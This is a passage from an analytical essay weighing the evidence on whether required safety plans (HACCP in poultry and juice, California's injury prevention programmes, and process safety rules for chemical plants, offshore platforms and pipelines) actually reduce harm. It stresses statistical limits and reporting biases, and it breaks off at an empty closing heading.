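The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) reports that the Department of Agriculture began a pilot project in July 2026 in which raw poultry plants can choose between two approaches. One uses critical control points, as in HACCP. The other is biomapping, in which a plant samples birds at several stages of the line to find where contamination rises or falls. Both concern the plant's process more than the safety of the poultry it sells.

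Testing has also become contentious. Beach (2026) reports in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* that the USDA now considers some methods it once approved unsatisfactory because they give false positives, and that a consumer group wants it to release the details. A pathogen limit is hard to enforce if companies and regulators don't trust the test.

### The juice rule

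The strongest evidence for a HACCP rule comes from fruit juice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most American food other than meat and poultry. After several outbreaks, including one from unpasteurised apple juice in 1996, it required juice processors to adopt HACCP. Larger firms had to comply from January 2002, small ones from 2003 and very small ones from 2004.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used CDC records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year from products containing juice. They also found that its benefits compared well with its costs. They used difference-in-differences, whereas the studies of the 1996 meat rule had no comparison group, and they estimated the effect on illness rather than contamination.

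A few outbreaks could have a large influence on the estimate of about 500 illnesses a year, because outbreaks are irregular and one bad batch can sicken hundreds of people. Since 1998 the FDA had also required a warning label on juice that processors had not treated to kill pathogens. If the label gradually persuaded customers to avoid untreated juice, the estimated effect of the HACCP rule may include some of the label's effect. But some processors may have begun treating their juice early to avoid the label, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

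The juice rule also contained a performance standard, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to credit planning. Each processor's HACCP system had to achieve a "5-log" reduction in the most relevant pathogen, meaning a 100,000-fold cut. Processors could choose how to do this and could sometimes combine treatments. For example, if sanitising the surface of oranges cuts bacteria a hundredfold (2 logs) and heating the juice cuts them a thousandfold (3 logs), the two together reach the required 5.

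The FDA had considered making pasteurisation compulsory but decided against it, arguing that no two processors use the same ingredients, techniques and buildings. This is close to Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation. But the 5-log requirement gave firms much less discretion than the meat rule did. A juice company could not simply write its existing practices into a plan if they left too many bacteria alive.

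HACCP may well work better for juice than for raw chicken because juice makers also have a control that is known to work. Heat kills the bacteria before the juice leaves the plant, and a laboratory can measure how many survive a given temperature and time. The critical limit in a juice plan can therefore be validated, with evidence that it reduces the hazard by a known amount. A chicken plant can chill and rinse its birds, but it sells them raw and leaves the cook to kill the bacteria.

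### How much credit the plans deserve

Ollinger and Moore compared meat and poultry plants in 2000 and estimated that required processes accounted for about a third of the reduction in *Salmonella*. They attributed the other two-thirds to things managers chose to do, such as buying better equipment or agreeing to strict contracts with customers. Required processes mattered most in plants with few other incentives, and in some they made up the entire safety system.

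A third would be a respectable contribution, but it isn't an estimate of what HACCP plans achieved, because the required processes include cleaning tasks, some of which long predate HACCP. The study also compares plants in a single year, so it can't show what changed when the rule came in. A well-run plant might both follow the rules carefully and have cleaner chicken for other reasons. Managers probably made some of their voluntary choices in response to the *Salmonella* limit, whose effect the study did not try to evaluate separately.

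There is also evidence that running a HACCP plan properly costs enough to give firms a reason to cut corners. Ollinger and Mueller estimated that a plant that performed about twice as many HACCP tasks badly as the average plant would save around $500,000 a year. The sceptics' argument about paper compliance depends on this kind of saving. Ollinger and Mueller thought the incentive to reduce effort might be stronger under HACCP than under the older rules, and that FSIS might therefore need to enforce more strictly.

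*Campylobacter*, however, offers rough evidence that planning can reduce hazards that no limit covers. This bacterium is common in chicken and causes a similar illness to *Salmonella*. The 1996 rule set no limit for it, and FSIS did not introduce one for chicken carcasses until 2011. According to Louis and colleagues, *Campylobacter* infections nevertheless moved towards their national target between 1997 and 2010, while *Salmonella* infections moved away from theirs. Plants' hazard analyses may have helped. But the rinses and chilling that plants used against *Salmonella* could have reduced *Campylobacter* too, and these national trends have no comparison group.

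The record in chicken fits the conditional view best. Plans may have contributed to the drop in contamination before 2000, and even the worst later year was better than the 20 percent baseline. After 2000, the plans stayed in place while contamination stagnated or rose, and it fell only when plants had reason to fear that customers would see their results. This is evidence against relying on a plan alone to keep reducing harm, but it doesn't show that the plans were useless. When FSIS made its threat in 2006, every plant already had a map of its process and a list of points where it could control contamination, which may be why so many improved within about a year. Testing this would require a group of chicken plants that faced the same limit and publicity without having to write a plan, and the United States has had no such group since 2000.

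## Do required safety programmes reduce workplace injuries?

Researchers can't use the chicken data to separate the effect of having a plan from the effect of acting on it, because inspectors found nearly every plant in compliance. California's workplace inspectors cite some employers for having no written safety programme and others for having one but failing to train workers or look for hazards, so researchers can study which failure matters for injuries.

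### Rules for ordinary employers

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to write and run an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The programme must name the person in charge and explain how the employer will enforce safe working practices, communicate with workers, survey the workplace for hazards, investigate injuries, correct unsafe conditions and train staff.

The main study of the rule is *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011). The 2011 version is a draft, and the research organisation RAND released the final version in January 2012. They note that California already had a rule with some of these elements. The 1991 version added to it and required inspectors to check the programme on almost every visit. Prescriptive rules, such as detailed standards for machine guards, stayed in force alongside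 the programme.

Norway adopted a similar duty, called "internal control", in January 1992. It requires all organisations to take and document systematic action on health and safety (Saksvik, Torvatn and Nytrø, 2003, *Systematic occupational health and safety work in Norway*). The approach came from the offshore oil industry, which adopted it in the 1980s after a rig disaster killed 123 workers. Critics complained that ordinary firms couldn't understand the rule, and in 1997 the government rewrote it to put more weight on what firms did and less on their documents.

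Two Canadian provinces acted earlier but required less. A 1979 law in Ontario made firms with more than 20 employees set up safety committees of workers and managers. A Quebec law from the same year required firms of about that size in riskier industries to have a prevention programme. In the United States, OSHA (2012) counted 34 states that required or encouraged safety programmes when it argued for a national rule.

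### Why a safer workplace can report more injuries

Most injury figures come from employers, and a good safety programme can lead them to record a larger share of injuries. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records 60 of them. A new programme prevents 20 injuries and teaches supervisors to record 90 percent of the rest. The factory now records 72 of its 80 injuries, so its reported total rises by 20 percent even though actual injuries fall by 20 percent.

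The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because California's rule expects employers to discipline workers who ignore safe practices, and a worker who fears discipline may not report a cut hand.

Politicians and regulators have both misread injury rates. In 1998 the chair of a US Senate committee challenged OSHA to explain why Washington, Hawaii and California, which all required safety programmes, had some of the highest injury rates in the country. Nobody mentioned that their death rates were among the lowest. Research cited by Mendeloff and colleagues found that the states with the lowest death rates in construction report the highest rates of nonfatal injuries.

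OSHA made the opposite mistake the same year when it pointed to the large fall in California's injury rate after 1991. The state cut workers' compensation benefits for injured employees in 1993, and smaller benefits give workers less reason to report injuries. California was also in a deep recession, and injury rates tend to fall when firms stop hiring inexperienced people.

Deaths are much harder to leave out of the records than nonfatal injuries, so Mendeloff and colleagues used them to compare California with other states. In construction, the industry with the most deaths, California's improvement in the early 1990s was about average for a large state. Across all industries, California's death rate fell less than the rest of the country's after 1992.

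That makes a very large effect unlikely, but a modest one could easily go undetected. If a state has 400 workplace deaths a year (another invented figure), the total will typically vary by about 20 from year to year through chance alone, because the standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root. A rule that prevented 5 percent of the deaths would also lower the total by about 20.

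Researchers can also check employers' figures against insurance claims and inspectors' findings. Insurance claims depend less on the employer's log, but changes in benefits also affect them. Inspectors' findings don't depend on the employer's reporting at all, but they measure workplace conditions rather than harm. Across inspected manufacturing plants, the correlation between violations per worker and reported injuries per worker is only about 0.1.

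### States with and without a mandate

The largest estimated benefit is in construction. Hamideh, Blatter and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction*, tracked injury rates among plumbing, electrical, painting and roofing contractors in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. They estimate that a mandatory programme cut injuries by 32 percent where few construction workers belonged to unions, and cut injuries that caused lost working days by 38 percent. The effect shrank as union membership rose. They suggest that unionised contractors gained less because joint apprenticeship schemes already gave their workers similar training.

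This pattern fits the supporters' theory that a mandate helps most where nobody was already doing the work. The effect was also strongest for serious injuries, which is mildly reassuring because employers probably find it easier to leave minor ones unreported.

But 32 percent is suspiciously large. OSHA predicted a fall of only about 12 percent if every employer adopted a programme, and an earlier comparison of states by Smitha and colleagues put the effect of a mandate at 4 to 13 percent. To allow for differences in reporting, Hamideh and colleagues adjusted for insurance premiums and for the share of Hispanic workers, who they thought might be less willing to challenge an employer over an unreported injury. Both are rough proxies, since nobody observes reporting differences directly. The study also leaves out deaths, which would be the most reliable check on them.

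Researchers disagree about which states have a mandate. Several states have a law but show no sign of enforcing it, so one study may count them as regulated while another does not.

### Norway, Ontario and the research reviews

Norwegian firms were slow to comply. In 1993, a year after the rule took effect, only 8 percent of surveyed firms had fully introduced internal control. Two-thirds had not started, and more than half of those had never heard of the rule. The share with a full system rose to 45 percent by 1996, but only to 47 percent by 1999. These figures are based on firms' self-reports, and Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, warn that managers may have overstated their progress.

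The evidence on harm is thin. The 1993 survey of 2,092 firms found that absence from work had improved more at firms that had gone further with internal control, but it found no significant relationship between internal control and accidents. The comparison ended in mid-1992, when the rule was six months old, so it mostly reflects differences between firms from before the rule could have had much effect.

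A later study surveyed workers in 237 Norwegian garages. Where managers reported a more complete system, mechanics had slightly less muscle and joint pain, but they were no less likely to have taken sick leave in the previous month. The difference in pain may be due to more conscientious managers rather than the system.

Ontario's 1979 law allows a better comparison because important parts of it applied to manufacturing but not to retail. Lewchuk and colleagues studied 637 workplaces from 1976 to 1989 and estimated that the law cut lost-time injuries by about 18 percent in manufacturing, with no significant change in retail. Injuries were trending upward in both industries, so the 18 percent is relative to a rate that would otherwise have kept rising. The law also gave workers a formal role in safety through committees, which may have mattered more than any written procedure.

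Robson and colleagues screened 4,807 publications for studies like these and found only nine good enough to use, five on mandatory systems and four on voluntary ones. All nine reported improvements, though not always in injuries; the Quebec study measured productivity.

The four studies of voluntary programmes may overstate the benefits. A Canadian hospital's compensation premiums fell by 23 percent in five years, compared with 7 percent across the province, and an Australian council cut its premiums by 52 percent. But three of the studies each looked at a single organisation and appear to have been written by people who had championed the system there. The four studies also include no failures, although by one estimate between 67 and 93 percent of comparable systems for managing product quality fail, which suggests that failures went unpublished.

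The published version of the review, Robson, Clarke and colleagues' *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (2007), included 13 studies, seven of voluntary systems and six of mandatory ones. Only one of the 13 was of high quality, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007). The reviewers declined to recommend for or against these systems. They said this was a judgement on the research and didn't mean the systems had failed.

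Later reviews are broader but don't settle the question. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 review of 100 studies, reports the largest effects for engineering controls, which remove or guard the hazard, and smaller but positive effects for regulation and enforcement. This supports safety law in general but provides little evidence on a duty to run a programme. *Effects of authorities' efforts to improve work environment and health*, a 2017 Norwegian review, found mostly observational studies and called for experiments in Nordic countries. *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* describes a later experiment in Norwegian home-care services, but it tests inspections and guidance instead of internal control, and its outcome is breaches of the rules.

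### The missing document and the missing training

The California study is more useful because it looks at the parts of a programme separately. Cal-OSHA, the state's safety agency, inspects 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year. Its inspectors find a violation of the programme rule on about a quarter of visits. Usually the employer has no written programme, and the typical fine is about $140. Inspectors cite a specific failure, such as not training workers, on only about 5 percent of visits.

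Mendeloff and colleagues first checked whether employers who broke the rule had worse safety records before the inspection, as they should have if programmes prevent injuries. They used employers' injury logs for 2,708 inspections and insurance records for about 5,200 single-site firms. They left out the inspection year where they could, because accidents had prompted many inspections.

Employers who had failed to train workers or investigate injuries had worse records, but employers with no written programme had slightly better records than the rest. Under-reporting may explain this, since more than half of these employers had fewer than 20 workers, and small firms record injuries less completely. Inspectors also found more than twice as many violations at workplaces without a written programme as at those with one. However, the insurance records showed the same pattern as the logs, and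 they should be less affected by under-reporting. Perhaps a small workshop can be reasonably safe without a written programme.

In the second test, the researchers compared injury rates in the year before an inspection with rates afterwards, to see whether employers improved more after a citation than other inspected employers did. They analysed accident investigations separately, because a serious accident may frighten managers into improving with or without a citation. The table converts the draft's estimates into percentages. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the citation made no difference.

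| What the inspector cited | Change in injury rate, ordinary inspections | Change in injury rate, accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No written programme | +16% (p = 0.26) | +9% (p = 0.55) |
| Any specific failure | −20% (p = 0.07) | −10% (p = 0.31) |
| Failure to train workers | −36% (p = 0.08) | −24% (p = 0.07) |
| Failure to survey hazards | +2% (p = 0.98) | −48% (p = 0.01) |
| Failure to investigate injuries | −24% (p = 0.38) | −7% (p = 0.83) |

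Requiring employers to write a missing safety programme document had no detectable benefit. When employers had to fix a specific failure, they had about 20 percent fewer injuries afterwards, or, according to Insurance Journal (2012), roughly one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. John Mendeloff, the lead researcher, called the effects "real, but not very large" in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

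The 20 percent fall may not be real. The test included only 475 ordinary inspections, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 37 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. A second set of data, built from injury reports that employers send to insurers, showed no effect of either kind of citation, but those data are poor because about a quarter of the required reports never arrive.

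Chance could also produce the contrast between the two kinds of citation. Employers cited for specific failures started with unusually high injury rates, while those cited for not having the document started with low ones. Some of the high rates would have fallen anyway and some of the low ones would have risen, which is the pattern in the table. The main description of the test lists adjustments for industry, year and penalties, but none for the starting rate. However, the insurance measure, which averages three years of claims, also shows worse records at firms that failed to train, so their problems were probably more than one unlucky year.

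If the contrast is real, it supports the sceptics' argument about paper compliance but not their conclusion that the whole duty is useless. Vendors sold ready-made programmes that an employer could adopt with almost no thought. Senior Cal-OSHA officials told the researchers that inspectors often did no more than ask for the document. Agency policy discouraged inspectors from citing employers under the more specific duties unless the violation was serious.

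The contrast gives less support to hazard analysis, which is central to HACCP and process safety management. The most consistent result in the table is for training, a fairly concrete task that a regulator could require without asking for a plan. The results for hazard surveys conflict, with a large improvement after accident investigations and none after other visits. Inspectors may have cited missing surveys after an accident because it showed that someone had overlooked a hazard.

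Inspectors made few employers fix specific failures. In the industries that RAND studied, about 2,500 inspections a year led to roughly 125 citations for such failures. If each citation prevented one injury, that would be about 125 fewer injuries a year. Employers who trained their workers without waiting for a citation may have prevented many more, but nobody surveyed what they did before and after 1991.

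Word of the rule also doesn't seem to have led many more employers to write a programme before their first inspection. Employers usually had one by their second inspection, but those first inspected in 2005 were no more likely to have one than those first inspected a decade earlier. Many had little reason to write one sooner, because the fine was so low and the chance of an inspection was small.

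Mendeloff and colleagues recommend that an inspector who finds an unguarded machine ask how the employer's safety programme allowed it, much as British inspectors ask about an employer's written risk assessment. The employer would then have to fix the programme as well as the machine. They think the effect could last longer than that of a fine, which studies usually find lasts only a year or two, but they call this "hardly guaranteed". Each visit would also take longer, so Cal-OSHA would reach even fewer workplaces.

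## Can an effect on rare disasters be shown? Chemical plants, offshore platforms and pipelines

Workplace injuries are common, yet Mendeloff and colleagues could barely detect an effect of California's safety programmes on them. Explosions and toxic releases that kill many people, which supporters of management-based regulation most want to prevent, are far rarer. Even if a rule halved them, detecting the drop would probably take decades of accident data.

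### How long it takes to see a halving

Suppose an industry has always averaged four major accidents a decade, and a new rule halves the rate (the figures are invented). If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k accidents in a decade is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where m is the average. With m = 4, the chances of no accidents, one and two are 1.8, 7.3 and 14.7 percent. So even if the rule did nothing, there would be a 24 percent chance of two accidents or fewer in the next decade, and the regulator could claim a success. Luck can also hide a real improvement. If the rule did halve the rate, there would still be a 14 percent chance of four or more accidents.

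To avoid crediting a useless rule, researchers usually require the number of disasters to be so low that there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing so few without the rule. A rule that halves the rate of rare disasters will often fail this test.

| Years after the rule | Accidents expected if the rule does nothing | Count needed to credit the rule | Chance of such a count if the rule halves the rate |
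|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 8 | 3 or fewer | 43% |
| 30 | 12 | 6 or fewer | 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 12 or fewer | 79% |

Researchers normally want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). Here that takes about 20 expected accidents, or 50 years of records, even if they know the exact accident rate before the rule. If they have to estimate that rate from past accidents, they need roughly a century of records before the rule and another century after it, and no industry keeps the same technology for that long.

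Bigger effects take less time to detect. A rule that cut major accidents by 80 percent would have more than an 80 percent chance of passing the test within 18 years. Researchers can therefore use accident counts to test claims of very large reductions, but not claims of modest ones.

### OSHA's forecast and the American record

OSHA's cost-benefit analysis for its process safety management (PSM) rule forecast that the rule would reduce risk by 80 percent in its sixth to tenth years, avoiding 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries and illnesses annually (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006, *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*). If 264 deaths are 80 percent of the total, OSHA must have expected accidents at these plants to kill about 330 people a year without the rule.

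Later records suggest a much smaller number. They come from the EPA's Risk Management Program, a 1996 rule whose requirements for the most hazardous processes follow OSHA's, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The rule also requires plants to send the EPA a plan with a worst-case scenario and a five-year accident history. According to Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* (2003), the first plans, due in June 1999, listed 1,913 serious accidents since 1994. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 2,038 and caused more than $1 billion in direct damage.

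That is about seven deaths a year. The two rules don't cover exactly the same plants. OSHA's rule may already have saved some lives, but it can hardly have been preventing 300 deaths a year while plants were still finishing their first hazard analyses. OSHA's starting figure was probably far too high, so the low death toll in the later records is little evidence that the rule worked.

Counting less serious accidents gives researchers enough cases to detect a change. By Rosenthal and colleagues' slightly higher count, 15,430 plants reported 1,970 accidents in five years, or 394 a year. Chance alone would change the annual total by about 20 from one year to the next, so a fall of 15 percent would be detectable quickly. Yet Michael Elliott, one of those colleagues, found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries from 1995 to 1999.

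This is mild evidence against a large, quick effect, because plants were completing their hazard analyses during those years. The evidence is only mild because the histories begin two years after OSHA issued its rule, so nobody can compare them with the years before it. Plants also compiled the histories in 1999 from memory and old files. If they left out more of the early accidents than the recent ones, a real decline could appear as no change.

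The average plant had only one reportable accident every 40 years, so a company can learn little about its system from its own accidents.

European records are similar. In 2004 Robin Pitblado found no evidence that the rate of major accidents reported under the Seveso Directives, the European Union's rules for hazardous plants, had fallen significantly over the previous 10 to 20 years. The average severity had not changed either. However, the EU added the requirement to run a safety management system in 1996, and much of the period he studied was before then.

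Rosenthal and colleagues see two possible explanations for the disappointing figures. Either good management systems don't prevent major accidents, or the rules haven't led firms to adopt good ones. They favour the second, but point out that neither the EU nor the EPA defined its requirements in a way that lets anyone tell in advance whether a system is effective. Without such a definition, someone who believes that good systems prevent accidents can attribute every accident to a bad system.

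### Looking for a comparison group

Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues (2004), in *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, used the EPA histories to examine which kinds of plant have more accidents. More hazardous plants had more accidents, as one would expect. So did plants whose parent companies had more debt relative to equity, while plants whose parents had larger sales had fewer. Companies short of money may put off maintenance, which could explain the debt result, but indebted companies may also own older plants.

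The researchers also found links between accidents and the other regulatory programmes a plant was under. These links don't show that the programmes affected accidents, since regulators have good reason to place more of them on dangerous plants. The Risk Management Program covered every plant in the data, so the study can't show how many accidents the plants would have had without it.

A researcher could compare plants that hold slightly more of a chemical than the threshold in these rules with uncovered plants that hold slightly less. The comparison is weakened because plants choose how much to hold, and some choose an amount that keeps them out of the rule.

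That avoidance may itself be an important safety benefit, because a plant that gets rid of a dangerous chemical can't release it. The EPA expected 33,000 plants to file plans in 1999, but only about 15,000 did. The agency accepts that it may have overestimated, but industry representatives and officials told Beierle that plants had a strong motive to change in order to avoid the programme. Under a similar New Jersey law, more than 80 percent of water treatment plants eliminated or reduced their use or storage of chlorine gas, according to the state's environmental commissioner.

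In these cases the threshold caused the change, much as a tax on storing dangerous chemicals would. The hazard analysis contributed little, although Beierle also reports anecdotes about firms that changed their processes because of what they learned while writing a plan. National figures on chlorine are less impressive than New Jersey's. The share of large and medium-sized water systems using the gas fell at about the same pace before and after Congress ordered the programme in 1990, from 91 percent in 1978 to 87 percent in 1989 and 84 percent in 1998. But the last figure predates the deadline for plans, and large cities such as Washington and Seattle were giving up the gas around that time.

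The Risk Management Program could also have been a test of whether planning works better when the public can learn about the hazard, as toxic-release figures suggest it does. The EPA wanted to put every plant's worst-case scenario online. These scenarios showed that a release at any of about 125 plants could endanger a million people or more. In 1999, after industry and the FBI warned that terrorists could use the information, Congress limited public access mostly to supervised reading rooms. By early 2002, only 33 people had used the federal reading rooms. Outsiders therefore put little pressure on these plants, and Beierle concludes that it is very difficult to judge whether the programme improved safety.

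### Korea's graded plants

South Korea has required process safety management since 1996 and supervises it more closely than the United States does. Plants must submit a safety report for government review, and officials later grade how well the plants carry it out. *The effectiveness of process safety management (PSM) regulation for chemical industry in Korea* (Kwon, 2006) reports that accidents and deaths fell during the requirement's first seven years.

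*Improvement Plan of Implementing Condition Assessment in Process Safety Management (PSM) System* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for a longer period. Plants covered by the rule together averaged 12.4 major accidents a year from 1996 to 2004 and 5.1 from 2005 to 2014. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but something other than the rule could have caused it. The series starts in the year the rule took effect, so it doesn't show whether accidents were already falling. Accidents fell from 20 in 1997 to 11 in 1998, when the Asian financial crisis had cut Korean industrial output, and were back up to 18 in 2003.

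Accidents then became more frequent again, partly because the government extended the rule to more plants in 2014 and clarified what counted as a major accident. Dividing by the number of plants helps correct for the extension. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the Process Safety Management System* (Yoo and Shim, 2023) reports 11 accidents at 1,638 plants in 2014 and 14 at 2,145 plants in 2021, or about 0.7 per 100 plants in both years. Annual counts in between ranged from 4 to 15, so year-to-year variation could obscure a modest improvement, but there is no sign of a continuing decline.

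In Yoo and Shim's tables, plants with fewer than 100 employees had worse grades than larger plants but fewer accidents per plant. These small plants made up 61 percent of all graded plants in 2021 and had 36 percent of the accidents from 2005 to 2021. That is about 4 accidents per 100 plants over the 17 years, compared with about 12 per 100 at larger plants. Yoo and Shim also cite the small plants' worse grades and 36 percent share of accidents as evidence that poor process safety management leads to accidents, but this doesn't account for the number of small plants. Larger plants presumably had more accidents because they have more equipment that can fail, so a fair test of the grades would compare plants of similar size and hazard.

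There are other reasons to doubt the grades. Lee and colleagues describe several accidents at well-graded plants, including a wastewater tank explosion that killed six people in Ulsan in July 2015. Documents accounted for 61 percent of a plant's grade and a check of the site for only 15 percent. In the 26 major accidents the researchers analysed, bad or ignored operating procedures made up about 20 percent of the causes, but the section on operating procedures accounted for only 4 percent of the grade.

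### What an investigation can and can't prove

The best-known accident at a plant covered by OSHA's rule happened on 23 March 2005 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. During a start-up, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its report in 2007.

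The refinery had written start-up procedures, a system for reviewing changes and a policy of investigating incidents, all of which the PSM rule requires. But operators routinely departed from the start-up procedure, which was out of date. The tower's level gauge gave a false reading and a separate alarm failed. The people who died were in or near temporary trailers, and staff had moved into a trailer before the refinery finished reviewing whether it was safe there. The vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents, which the Board said BP had failed to investigate.

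OSHA later cited BP for more than 300 violations. Texas City therefore shows that a covered plant can keep the required documents and still run dangerously, but not what would have happened if the refinery had followed them.

Investigations like this one have persuaded many engineers that bad management causes most major accidents. An official guide to the Seveso II Directive, quoted by Rosenthal and colleagues, says that management system failures contributed to over 85 percent of the accidents reported in Europe. How strongly this supports requiring management systems depends on how common the same failures are at plants that have no accidents.

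Suppose 850 of 1,000 plants have some weakness that an investigator would call a management failure (these figures are invented). Over ten years there are 20 accidents, 17 of them at plants with a weakness. Investigators will correctly report that weaknesses were present in 85 percent of accidents. Yet the accident rate is 2 percent both at plants with a weakness and at plants without one. Investigators don't write reports on operations that go well, so a collection of accident investigations can't show how often a safety process succeeds, however thorough each investigation is.

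Rosenthal and colleagues propose a case-control study to fill the gap. Researchers would compare how safety is managed at plants that have had an accident and at similar plants that haven't. Say that 60 percent of the accident plants had overdue maintenance on critical equipment, compared with 30 percent of the others. The odds of overdue maintenance are then 1.5 to 1 at the accident plants and 0.43 to 1 at the others, so overdue maintenance is associated with about 3.5 times the risk of an accident. This design suits rare events because researchers start with accidents that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones.

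The maintenance records would have to predate the accident, since people who have just seen an explosion remember warnings they might otherwise have forgotten. Even then, the result would show only which practices are associated with safety, not that a law can make a reluctant company adopt them.

### Offshore platforms and pipelines

Disasters are also rare in offshore oil, which makes the effect of regulation hard to measure. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Miller, who was a British safety engineer before the explosion, recalls that the job then was largely to comply with prescriptive rules. Afterwards, operators had to write a "safety case" demonstrating that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, and get the regulator to accept it.

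Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. But if one would have happened every 25 years on average under the old rules, and the safety-case regulations of 1992 changed nothing, there would still be a 26 percent chance of none in the 34 years since.

Studies of smaller accidents offshore have been inconclusive. Rosenthal and colleagues describe research by Mearns and colleagues with 13 oil and gas companies, which compared management practices across installations. Deaths and major injuries were too few to analyse separately. In the first year of the study, a smaller share of workers reported accidents on installations with stronger management commitment, but in the second year no management practice was linked to that share.

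Comparisons between countries are no clearer. *Comparison of Global PSM Regulations* (Temme, Patel and Shetye, 2024) reports that Prerna Jain and colleagues studied American, British, Norwegian and Australian data and found neither safety cases nor the American approach clearly better. In their own data, Temme and colleagues, students at Purdue University, found fewer deaths per incident after countries regulated process safety, but no fall in the number of incidents. This evidence is weak because they drew their incidents from course investigations and a list of the industry's largest losses, and did not control for other changes. In the Korean figures, by contrast, deaths per accident rose from about 0.7 before 2005 to 1.1 afterwards.

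American regulators began to require safety management systems offshore in November 2011, after a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. They had already tightened the technical rules for wells in 2010, and oil companies built new equipment to cap blowouts. Fifteen years is too short to show a change in how often such rare disasters happen. Even with a longer record, researchers would struggle to tell which of these measures had caused an improvement.

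An effect should be easier to show for pipelines, because they fail more often and the rule covers only part of the network. Since the early 2000s, American operators have had to run "integrity management" programmes for pipes in high consequence areas, mainly places where a rupture could kill many people. Operators must assess the condition of each pipe, rank the risks and schedule repairs. In 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that failures from corrosion and defective materials had stayed low on the covered gas transmission lines, but found no evidence that incidents there had declined overall. Perhaps the programmes control the hazards they were designed to detect but miss others, such as damage from digging.

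A programme can also miss a hazard it should find. In September 2010 a gas pipeline covered by such a programme exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The operator's records described the pipe as seamless, but it had a defective welded seam, so an analysis based on those records could not have identified the defect.

The National Academies committee studied rules for two hazardous industries in four countries at the request of the American pipeline regulator. It concluded that management-based rules can be valuable for complex risks that vary from site to site, if regulators and firms are capable enough. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, written by a committee member and the committee's staff director, adds that a reduction in catastrophic failures would be particularly hard to demonstrate. The committee's support is therefore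 based more on reasoning and case studies than on counts of disasters.

### Do warning signs predict disasters?

Since disasters are too rare to count, engineers count leading indicators, which are events that may come before a disaster, such as leaks, near misses and overdue maintenance. A plant's control system already records many of them. *Improve Process Safety with Near-Miss Analysis* (Oktem, Seider and colleagues, 2013) divides the readings of a variable such as pressure into coloured belts. Green is normal, yellow starts at the first alarm, orange at the second, and red at the threshold for an emergency shutdown. Managers can then see whether a process is straying from normal further or more often than it used to. Two of the four researchers work for a company called Near-Miss Management, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

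Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program take an event in which some safeguards failed and estimate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) discusses this program among other models.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of plants has 10 events a year that each leave only one safeguard working, and that this safeguard fails once in 500 times. The expected number of disasters is 10 × 1/500 a year, or one every 50 years. If a new safety process halves the number of events, the estimated risk also halves. At the old rate, two years of data would be expected to contain 20 events, enough to detect the change with about 80 percent power. Detecting it by counting disasters would take a thousand years of data.

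This gain depends on the last safeguard failing as rarely as before and independently of the others, and neither is guaranteed. A company that stops maintaining its alarms has probably stopped maintaining its relief valves too, so a disaster can become much more likely while the number of recorded events barely changes. A new process might also prevent only the kinds of event that rarely lead to anything worse.

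There is little direct evidence that leading indicators predict disasters. Hurst and colleagues tested an attitude survey and a management audit at six hazardous chemical sites in four European countries. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the sites' records of leaks and injuries were too poor to establish robust correlations with the results. Even leaks are rare at any one site. About 1,200 British plants under the Seveso rules reported some 150 dangerous releases a year, or roughly one per plant every eight years, so a useful test would need hundreds of plants.

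Some indicators of disaster risk are clearly worse than others. Before the Texas City explosion, BP was reassured by a falling rate of personal injuries at its refineries, but most such injuries come from slips, falls and handling tools, which have little to do with whether a tower overflows. The eight releases from the vent stack were a much better warning. That judgment benefits from hindsight, however, and nobody has counted how many refineries had similar releases and no disaster.

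After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked for common national safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010. The standard arranges indicators in four tiers, from serious releases at the top to everyday measures such as overdue inspections at the bottom. The top two tiers can be compared across companies, while the lower two are mainly for a plant's own use. Releases in the top two tiers look like the best compromise for judging a rule. They are far more common than disasters and are usually a necessary step towards one, and a company can't improve its figures just by filing more forms, although it can fail to report releases.

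### The American rule in 2026

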